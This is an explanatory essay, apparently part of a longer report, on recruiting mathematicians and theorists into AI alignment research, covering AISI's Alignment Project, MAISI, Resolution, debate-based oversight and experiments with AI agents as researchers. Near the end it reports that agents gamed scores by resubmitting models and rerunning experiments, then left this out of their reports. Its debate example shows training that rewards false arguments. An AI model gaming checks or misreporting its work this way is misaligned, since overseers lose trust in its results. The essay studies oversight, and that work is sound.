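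Levine reports a similar theorem that, for all networks of this simple, linear kind, the encoding determines the outcome regardless of the starting weights. The problem is open for networks with a hidden layer, even if that layer has only two neurons and the coin never moves.

The question is precise because it leaves out much of the original worry:

| The worry | The mathematical question |
|---|---|
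| The AI could learn any of many wrong goals, including some nobody has thought of | There are two possible rules, and both are known |
| Developers train a huge model in several stages | A tiny network copies correct moves |
| The AI could do harm in any new situation | The network makes one move in a chosen test position |
| The AI may recognise a test and behave well until it is over | The network cannot recognise a test |

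A solution would help explain why training produces one rule rather than another when both fit the same data. It would not cover the treacherous turn, which requires an AI that knows when people are watching. It would also be hard to apply to a language model, where nobody chooses a single number like k. No proof can settle which parts of the theorem still hold there, so someone who understands both the mathematics and language models would have to work that out.

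AI has made it much easier to produce questions like this. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether the problems were unsolved, well stated and plausibly relevant to safety, and Levine started a public list with those that passed. A shortage of well-stated problems is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2022. But "plausibly relevant" is a low standard, and choosing the few problems that matter still takes research taste.

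### The UK's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried outsourcing on a larger scale. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. New partners added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or an average of about £450,000 a project.

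AISI restated the alignment problem in each discipline's terms. It asked economists to find incentives that would lead strategic AI agents to good outcomes, and learning theorists to explain how training shapes behaviour in new situations, which is also the subject of the coin problem. It asked complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, how to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisors. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* restates this as whether a verifier with limited computing power can solve problems by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. Complexity theorists have studied similar questions since the 1980s, and AISI lists one of the pioneers, Shafi Goldwasser, among the project's advisers.

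One proposed way to supervise AIs is debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. In a recent version, one AI breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Its designers proved that when both AIs play as well as they can, the claims are correct most of the time.

AISI then lists the theorem's weaknesses and offers them as research problems. The AI that makes the estimates needs more computing power than its opponent. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an extremely slow algorithm. Human judges make systematic mistakes, which a debater could exploit. The theorem also needs several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an AI supports a claim with five pieces of evidence, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If they all come from the same source,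 the chance is 1 in 5, and the judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

This is a better way to hand over a problem than asking for "a solution to alignment", but it biases which problems get studied. UK AISI notes that researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter to the whole. It also says its agenda is most detailed where its own staff and collaborators have worked, including on debate. A funder that hands out only its best-stated problems may get a lot of progress on those and little on the rest.

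The grants let academics keep using the tools they know. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what an AI should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, so that developers can better predict them. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is designing an AI that checks hypotheses and has as little agency as possible.

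OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI companies are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It also calls for outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

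The project has shown that many academics will apply for grants of £50,000 to £1 million, far less than people had proposed offering Tao. It is only 17 months old, and AISI's summary counts awards but gives no research findings, so it is too early to judge how much the work has helped. AISI first promised another round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Former staff have since founded Resolution, the alignment organisation that Coefficient is backing. A single round of grants is a weak reason for a professor to change subject when they must promise a student several years of support.

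### Jacob Tsimerman's change of subject

At a press conference on July 23, 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. He had just received the Fields Medal, which Tao also holds, for work that included helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a major problem in number theory and geometry. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he made the move because he thought the best place to do safety work was inside a company building AI.

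Less than seven weeks later, Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Accounts differ on whether he took the OpenAI job. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that he founded the institute instead. He is now MAISI's scientific director. The institute is independent of OpenAI but will work with it and other AI companies.

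MAISI received the $10 million grant that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days, and it is looking for more funders. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027. Colbourn had once imagined paying Tao alone $10 million and his university another $5 million.

Yudkowsky's claim was about people who are not interested, so Tsimerman's case does not refute it. Tsimerman was interested without being paid to be. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all of humanity. He also expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), and he has stopped taking graduate students because he cannot promise them a career.

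The main change since 2022 is that mathematicians may have less to lose by leaving their subject. The mathematician who started the 2026 forum thread wrote that colleagues who had disbelieved warnings about AI a year earlier were now asking what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer. The mathematician also wrote that some leading researchers were leaving for OpenAI without having thought about the danger for even five minutes. The first aim was therefore to keep people from speeding up AI, and recruiting them to alignment was a much less important second aim.

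It is hard to say how many mathematicians would follow Tsimerman. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 people at the congress where he received his medal, and many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least for now. But the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week programme in late 2025, started from the observation that many mathematicians want to contribute but see no clear way in.

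If AI overtakes mathematicians by the summer of 2028, as Tsimerman forecasts, the people his institute recruits will have only about 18 months in which their skill at proving theorems is scarce. But he wants them mainly because they are used to working without knowing the answers, and he argues in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe. A commenter in the forum thread similarly described mathematics as inventing languages for things that people could not previously discuss.

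Another commenter, who had worked on the theory of agency, doubted that anyone could point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. If the commenter is right, the professors will do competent work on whatever problems they receive, and MAISI's value will depend on who chooses those problems. Critch's involvement helps, because he has worked on both the mathematics and the risks.

### Slow universities and an insular field

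Academic publishing is too slow for AI and poorly suited to the nature of the problem. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares that delay to three years in other fields. Colbourn worried that academics, who need publications to get jobs, would produce small results that attract citations but do little for safety. He suggested telling fellows that they weren't expected to publish and having them discuss their work in confidence with a panel, but he acknowledged that this might not suit a university that awarded the grant.

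When peer review is too slow, MAISI will skip it and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says he would be delighted if someone else solved the problem first. Fields medallists and most professors with permanent jobs can take that attitude without hurting their careers, but mathematicians still looking for a permanent job probably can't. This is a practical reason for the institute to invite faculty.

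Peer review can also miss mistakes. In 2019, Critch published a theorem in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* about programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate, and the theorem gave conditions under which both do. While checking a problem for Levine, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof. Critch corrected the faulty assumption, and other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Checking a proof in Lean can catch errors that referees miss, but it can't establish whether the theorem matters for safety.

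Universities also lack money and equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and the average computer science PhD student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, though some company employees have little more access than academics do. These shortages hinder empirical research much more than theory, and anyone with a laptop can run experiments on the coin problem.

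The safety field puts up barriers of its own. Many of its researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the related Alignment Forum, where new members must first win the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' distrust of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

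Familiarity saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, found it much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. But academics complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with earlier work. A close community is also more likely to share a mistake, like the research programmes in the earlier example that could all fail together. Mathematicians and economists trained outside that community may be useful mainly because they would make different mistakes.

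Researchers who join a company face different limits. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and said it was much easier to make claims about the benefits of AI than about its dangers. An outside institute avoids this review, but it may need the companies' goodwill to learn how their newest systems work.

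MAISI is still close to the existing field. It is in the Bay Area, its first money came from the field's largest funder, and one of its founders has worked on AI safety for years. That should help visiting professors quickly learn which problems the field considers important, but they could also learn to overlook the same things the field does. They will have to finish most of their research back at their universities, where colleagues who don't share the field's assumptions can question it.

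## Resolution: one large organisation for alignment theory

Resolution, a new nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to bring theorists together permanently and give them a large supply of AI labour. MAISI, by contrast, will bring professors together for only a semester. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced Resolution on June 10, 2026, in a post titled *Sequent*, the organisation's original name. Two weeks later, Irving explained that they had changed the name because a friend had just founded a company called Sequent.

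### Founders, staff and money

The seven founders came from two groups that had already worked together. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Irving was AISI's chief scientist and had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. This is a mathematical theory of learning in systems, such as neural networks, where many different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply the theory to alignment.

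Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years. It was approaching 30 after a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, partly because it had absorbed Timaeus. An advert for an operations job on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months.

Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far. Its grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The founders hope to raise at least ten times their initial budget if they can show that AI agents speed up many lines of research at once.

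Much of the money is for computing. Resolution's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* offers salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. If 60 people earned an average of $346,000, the second-lowest rate, salaries would cost about $21 million a year. Over three years, that would leave nearly $100 million of the full grant for computing and other expenses.

### Many bets and a few directors

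AI companies mostly train models to behave well, watch them closely and fix what goes wrong. Irving thinks this could work, but all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will continue outside it.

A better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn could provide some of those reasons. Resolution also wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It hopes to find proofs that hold under simplifying assumptions about training, then persuade developers to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

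The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. They plan to pursue several in parallel and accept that all of them could fail. The main areas include:

| Area | A question it tries to answer |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can people supervise an AI that is better than they are at the task? |
| Learning theory | What behaviour will a given kind of training produce? |
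| Personas | Why do a model's traits come in bundles, so that training it to write insecure code also changes its opinions? |
| Agent foundations | How should an agent reason about itself and about other agents? |
| Philosophy | What should "honesty" mean when someone trains a model to be honest? |

A handful of research directors will run these areas. Each will have wide freedom in research, hiring and team culture, and will report to Irving. The directors will share engineers, security and software for automating research.

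Irving does not intend to move everything to one favourite approach, even if superintelligence seems close. Extra spending on a single area brings diminishing returns. If progress grows with the square root of spending, as in the earlier examples with λ = 0.5, moving a fifth of the budget from the favourite to another area reduces progress on the favourite by only 11%. It also produces 45% of the progress that the whole budget would have produced in the other area. Irving also expects people to be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligence, so there may never be a clear signal to concentrate on one approach.

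The agent foundations team gives an early idea of how much freedom the areas have. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, by Jeremy Gillen, lists its members as Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. They will continue MIRI's style of research. Gillen thinks their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority than most technical research. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Few employers would welcome such statements in a new team's announcement, so their inclusion suggests that the team has some freedom. Disagreements over who gets the computing budget will be a harder test of the directors' independence.

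### Six exchanges in three years

Resolution's most distinctive argument for a single organisation is that separate groups would exchange ideas too slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges. Asking another group a question and getting an answer takes two exchanges, so there is time for only three such questions one after another.

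Suppose a result needs eight steps that alternate between two groups, and each step takes two months of work. If the groups exchange results only every six months, each group must wait four months after the other finishes a step before it can begin the next, and the result takes 44 months. If the groups work in the same building, they can share results immediately and finish in 16 months.

| Work in each step | Exchange every six months | Immediate exchange |
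|---|---|---|
| Six months | 48 months | 48 months |
| Two months | 44 months | 16 months |
| Two weeks | About 42 months | About 4 months |

Close contact therefore reduces the time researchers spend waiting between serial steps, but not the time they spend thinking. It helps with Soares's 25-year blocks only if researchers spend much of those 25 years waiting for one another. The last row shows why the argument fits an organisation that relies on AI agents. If agents cut a step from two months to two weeks, separate groups gain almost nothing, because they already spend nearly all their time waiting.

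But separate groups don't have to wait six months. If they talked once a month, they would finish the two-month steps as quickly as people in one building. The founders' main example of useful contact is the collaboration between AISI and Timaeus, which began while they were separate organisations, and some of Resolution's staff will work remotely from London and Melbourne. Sharing a building probably helps most with connections that nobody knew to look for, which no formula for waiting time includes.

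A large organisation can also use one security team for all its research areas, which matters because AI companies may not share their strongest models with outsiders who can't protect them. The founders considered joining a company, which would have solved the problem of access. They stayed outside because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They also expect it to be easier to speak out from outside if they find only obstacles.

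### Debate and learning theory

Resolution hopes to use several connections between fields, including one between learning theory and debate, in which two AIs argue before a judge. Theorists usually ask whether debate is safe at equilibrium, where neither AI can do better by changing only its own strategy. But training starts with what the AIs can already do and strengthens whatever has been winning, so a debate game could have a safe equilibrium that training never reaches. Learning theory might explain when this happens.

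An invented game shows how. One AI, the proposer, offers either an honest argument or a long, confusing argument for something false. The other, the critic, either expresses a general doubt or searches for a specific flaw. The table gives the proposer's chance of convincing the judge:

| Proposer's argument | Critic expresses a general doubt | Unskilled critic searches | Skilled critic searches |
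|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Confusing and false | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The proposer is honest at every equilibrium of this game. If it ever made false arguments, a skilled critic would do best by searching, and the proposer would then win 10% of those debates instead of 60%. Someone who studied only the equilibria would conclude that the method is safe.

Now suppose that both AIs start untrained and that the critic can become skilled only by practising.

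1. Against a false argument, an unskilled search wins 10% of the time and a general doubt wins 20%.
2. Training strengthens the general doubts, so the critic stops searching before it becomes any good at it.
3. False arguments now win 80% of the time and honest ones 60%, so the proposer learns to make false arguments.

Training ends with the judge accepting four out of five false arguments. The safe equilibrium still exists, but the critic would have to get worse results for a while before reaching it.

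One remedy would be to begin with short arguments. If an unskilled critic can find the flaw in a short false argument 30% of the time, searching for it is better from the start than raising a general doubt. The critic therefore keeps practising, and developers can gradually make the arguments longer. To do this with a real model, they would need to know how fast its skill grows and when it is likely to give up searching. Researchers who understand training could tell the designers of debate which starting conditions are safe, and learn from them which outcomes to aim for.

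Better training doesn't help if the critic can't learn to find the flaw at all. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. Barnes had fixed several earlier loopholes but got stuck on this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

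In the invented game, even a practised critic would then lose 90% of the time when it searched. The equilibrium itself would be dishonest, and researchers would need new rules for the debate. Irving separates the two problems in a forum comment. One is whether the full reasoning process that a debate stands in for would stay safe despite small errors. The other is whether training produces anything close to that process. Learning theory is most likely to help with the second problem.

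### Theory as a filter

AI agents can already produce more research than people can check. Resolution's answer is to use theory as a filter, so ideas must survive mathematical scrutiny as well as experiments. Its founders think a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and even an informal near-proof is worth hundreds.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. An experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, leaving about 58 ideas, of which nine are good. A theoretical check then passes 90% of the remaining good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, leaving about 13 ideas, of which eight are good. The second check raises the share of good ideas from 15% to 62%, and senior researchers have far less to read.

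The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the theory uses the same wrong assumption as the experiment, it might pass half of the remaining bad ideas, and only a quarter of the final list would be good. Resolution accepts that its proofs will be about simplified models, so it will still need experiments after a formal proof.

Irving concludes that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because a proof gives an AI agent a clear signal of success. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, instead thinks theoretical work is harder to automate, because nothing reliably shows what counts as progress.

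Irving and Cotton-Barratt are mostly talking about different parts of theory. Irving's argument is about proving a theorem that somebody has already stated, while Cotton-Barratt's is about deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. In the debate example, an agent could quickly verify that every equilibrium is honest, but it would have more trouble noticing that equilibrium was the wrong thing to check. Resolution's launch post says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet have the research taste of the best people. The filter will therefore remove many bad proofs but fewer badly chosen questions.

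Irving hopes people can supply the definitions quickly. He thinks few strong theorists have tried, so some useful definitions may be fairly simple, and a good mathematical model of how a superintelligence reasons might take six months or a year. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, he expects the situation to be "very rough". His hope depends on Soares's serial blocks being short. MIRI's record gives this mixed support, since logical induction took about two years but a good definition of corrigible behaviour did not lead to a way of producing that behaviour.

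Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, partly because of the convincing mistakes described in "Automated alignment is harder than you think", which Irving co-wrote. The founders expect people and coding agents to work together at first, with ordinary precautions such as having another company's model check the work. Before joining, Gillen worried that tools for automating alignment research might also speed up AI capabilities. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing models and avoid research that would improve them in general.

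### What smaller groups could lose

Resolution may weaken the rest of the field by hiring its senior people. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that Resolution may be making the shortage worse. It also pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer. In the 2025 count, organisations devoted to theory had only about 12 technical staff in total, so losing even five of them to Resolution would be a major setback for those organisations.

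The effect on the field depends on where Resolution's researchers come from. If ten theorists leave small alignment groups and become 30% more productive at Resolution, the field gains the equivalent of three people, minus the damage to the groups they left. If they come from universities where they worked on something else, it gains the equivalent of 13. Irving wants to attract mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists from outside the field, but he has competition from MAISI and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). The cryptographers and other researchers building RESI want to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition.

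Resolution's replies concern money and access. Its grant includes a small budget for regranting, or passing money on to other researchers and to services the field shares. The founders promise to recommend smaller groups to funders, publish quickly by default, and share their automation software where they can. Regranting helps a group that lacks money, but not one that has just lost its research lead. Sharing software may also conflict with the security that AI companies require for access to their models.

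A large organisation could also narrow the range of ideas. Its directors choose their own research, but Irving and his colleagues choose the directors, and one funder pays for all of them. Frequent contact spreads mistaken assumptions as easily as good ideas. Resolution says that people in one area may notice an obstacle that others have missed. This is plausible if they came with different assumptions and feel free to disagree.

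The alternative is to spread the money more widely. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which supports 60 separate projects. Separate teams are less likely to share a mistake, but many will be too small to hire engineers or obtain the strongest models. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* also invites founders to start new AI safety initiatives, so Coefficient is not relying on one large organisation. Those founders will often need the same kind of experienced people as Resolution.

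Junior researchers have the most to lose from Resolution's hiring plan, which at launch excluded people who still needed substantial mentoring. The founders admitted that this might reduce opportunities for junior researchers and asked for ideas, such as temporary posts for young researchers with their own agendas. There are already some exceptions. Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers later, and a co-founder is mentoring fellows at MATS, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*.

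The earlier example, in which one trainee in four became a lead, gives a rough idea of how much Resolution could slow the field's growth. If 20 of the original 100 leads joined Resolution and stopped supervising, the field would have 180 leads after three years instead of 200, and 660 after nine years instead of 800. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two or three years, in which case the loss is small and these leads are probably more useful doing research. But he also thinks it could take 10 or 20 years, and then Resolution would need the people it had chosen not to train.

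## AI agents as alignment researchers

Resolution expects AI agents to do a growing share of its research, and handing alignment research to agents is now one of the leading proposals for making superintelligence safe. If thousands of agents can do this research, the number of people the field hires and trains matters much less. Early human research may also become obsolete, because agents could repeat years of it in weeks. But agents may need people to choose their problems and recognise good answers. In that case, the people who started early will be the ones who can use the agents.

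### Adding and multiplying

The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, and people do some of it while agents do the rest. In the multiplicative model, people supervise the agents, and the value of the agents' work depends on how well those people understand the subject.

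Suppose people do 100 person-years of useful research before agents take over, and agents then do the equivalent of 900. In the additive model the total is 1,000. To make the models comparable, suppose the multiplicative model gives 1,000 from the same inputs. The totals then change like this:

| | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much human research | 1,100 | 2,000 |
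| Twice as much agent research | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Half as much human research | 950 | 500 |
| No human research | 900 | 0 |

A funder who believes the additive model would spend little on human research now and concentrate on making agents plentiful and safe to use. In the multiplicative model, early research is far more valuable. The post offers a guess that each unit of research experience gained today will be worth ten times as much when agents do most of the work. Ord estimates that specific research has less than a tenth of the value if done early instead of later, and a factor of ten would cancel that discount. But the guess assumes that people have spent the early years on the problems the agents will need help with.

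One commenter doubted that supervision would limit agents for long. The commenter thought people should work on monitoring and controlling agents, which would help every area of research by letting developers use stronger agents without taking more risk. The post's author replied that nobody can tell whether two plans are equally risky without the basic science that early research is supposed to provide. The commenter was willing to treat two plans as equally risky if a safety team was equally worried by both. That is easier to establish, but it depends on the team worrying about the right things.

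Another commenter thought language models multiply a person's competence, and so make matters worse when that competence is negative. The commenter found models useful only when he or she almost knew the answer already, because they usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

The multiplicative model may be right only for now. Once agents can choose and judge research as well as people can, human understanding stops limiting what they achieve. How close agents are to that point depends a great deal on the kind of research.

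### Ten failures with a score

Agents have done best on problems where a test can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, the experiment went like this:

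1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Opus checked the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.
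5. The agents posted their results where the others could see them and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each training method on three to five tests. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that the method closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

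For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced bad behaviour in almost every condition of a separate audit, in which another AI tried to provoke it over several turns.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned for eight hours.

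The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Suppose 150 methods each truly close 30% of the gap, and each measurement is typically off by 3 points. The best of the 150 would appear to close about 38%, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, about 33%. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the improvements on the unseen tests, but it makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it is.

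The most interesting result for the multiplicative model comes from comparing 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion didn't noticeably help the agents on these problems.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. Both groups had read the same survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique published by human researchers in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run, which they did only once, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. People had also written the tests, and agents that worked towards a single test did not find methods that carried over to others. Early human research therefore helped the agents in written form, without the researchers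 there to supervise.

The experiment also gives some idea of how well agents divide research. The five agents closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they could not, again in a single run. So they seem to benefit from sharing, but they also converge on similar methods, which limits how much adding more agents would help.

The speed depended on short experiments. When five agents share 150 attempts, each makes about 30 in a row, which takes less than two days at an hour and a half per attempt. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. If each attempt takes a week as a result, 30 in a row take 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

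In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This test is closer to the plan of using each model to align the next. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody measured failures outside the ten.

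### Judging proposals and inventing methods

Chen and colleagues had already decided which failures to study and how to measure them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of decision by asking them which of two safety research proposals is better. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

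The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The results for each model are uncertain by about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Models can evidently improve at other tasks without improving at this one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

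Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

The human figure of 77% applies to pairs on which people were especially likely to agree. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but researchers also differed about what would work and what mattered. Before the discussion, they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The test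 shows that models do not share experienced researchers' preferences, but it does not show that the models choose worse research.

Models may do better at smaller decisions. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, describes an Anthropic study of real research sessions. It reports that judges preferred the next step proposed by Opus 4.7 to the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and the step proposed by a Claude Mythos model in 60%. If the report is accurate, a model can continue a project as well as a researcher and still be poor at choosing one.

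*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The models found the subjects that researchers went on to study, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found opportunities that people missed.

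Inventing a method is hard for agents even when someone else has chosen the goal and how to score it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique, unknown to either model, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models also fell short of the human result, even though they probably knew the paper describing it from their training data.

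This is capabilities research, but it helps explain why the agents in the alignment study did so well. Those agents started from small models and could improve them by adapting published methods, while the agents in Owen and Bye's test had to beat a strong existing method with something new. Foundational research looks more like Owen and Bye's task, except that it usually has no score.

Agents in both studies also tried to get better results by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of the 39 an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical experiments until one gave a better result by chance, and their reports either left this out or barely mentioned it. Owen and Bye had to check everything by hand, which reduces the time agents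 save.

### Proofs with a fixed statement

Agents are much stronger when a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

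Work like this divides well because an agent can use a lemma, an intermediate result, before anyone has proved it. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, each relying on the one before, and each takes two days to write out and check. One agent would need 20 days. If the ten statements are fixed in advance, ten agents can work at the same time, each assuming that the previous lemma is true, and finish in two days. If the third statement turns out to be false, the agents working on the later ones may have to start again, which is why it helps so much that people had already worked out the proof.

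So the commenter who replied to Soares that mathematics is almost uniquely serial was wrong about at least this part of it. Agents can also find proofs that no human has found. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. That is much harder than checking a known proof, and it leaves little reason to think that agents lack the mathematical ability for alignment theory.

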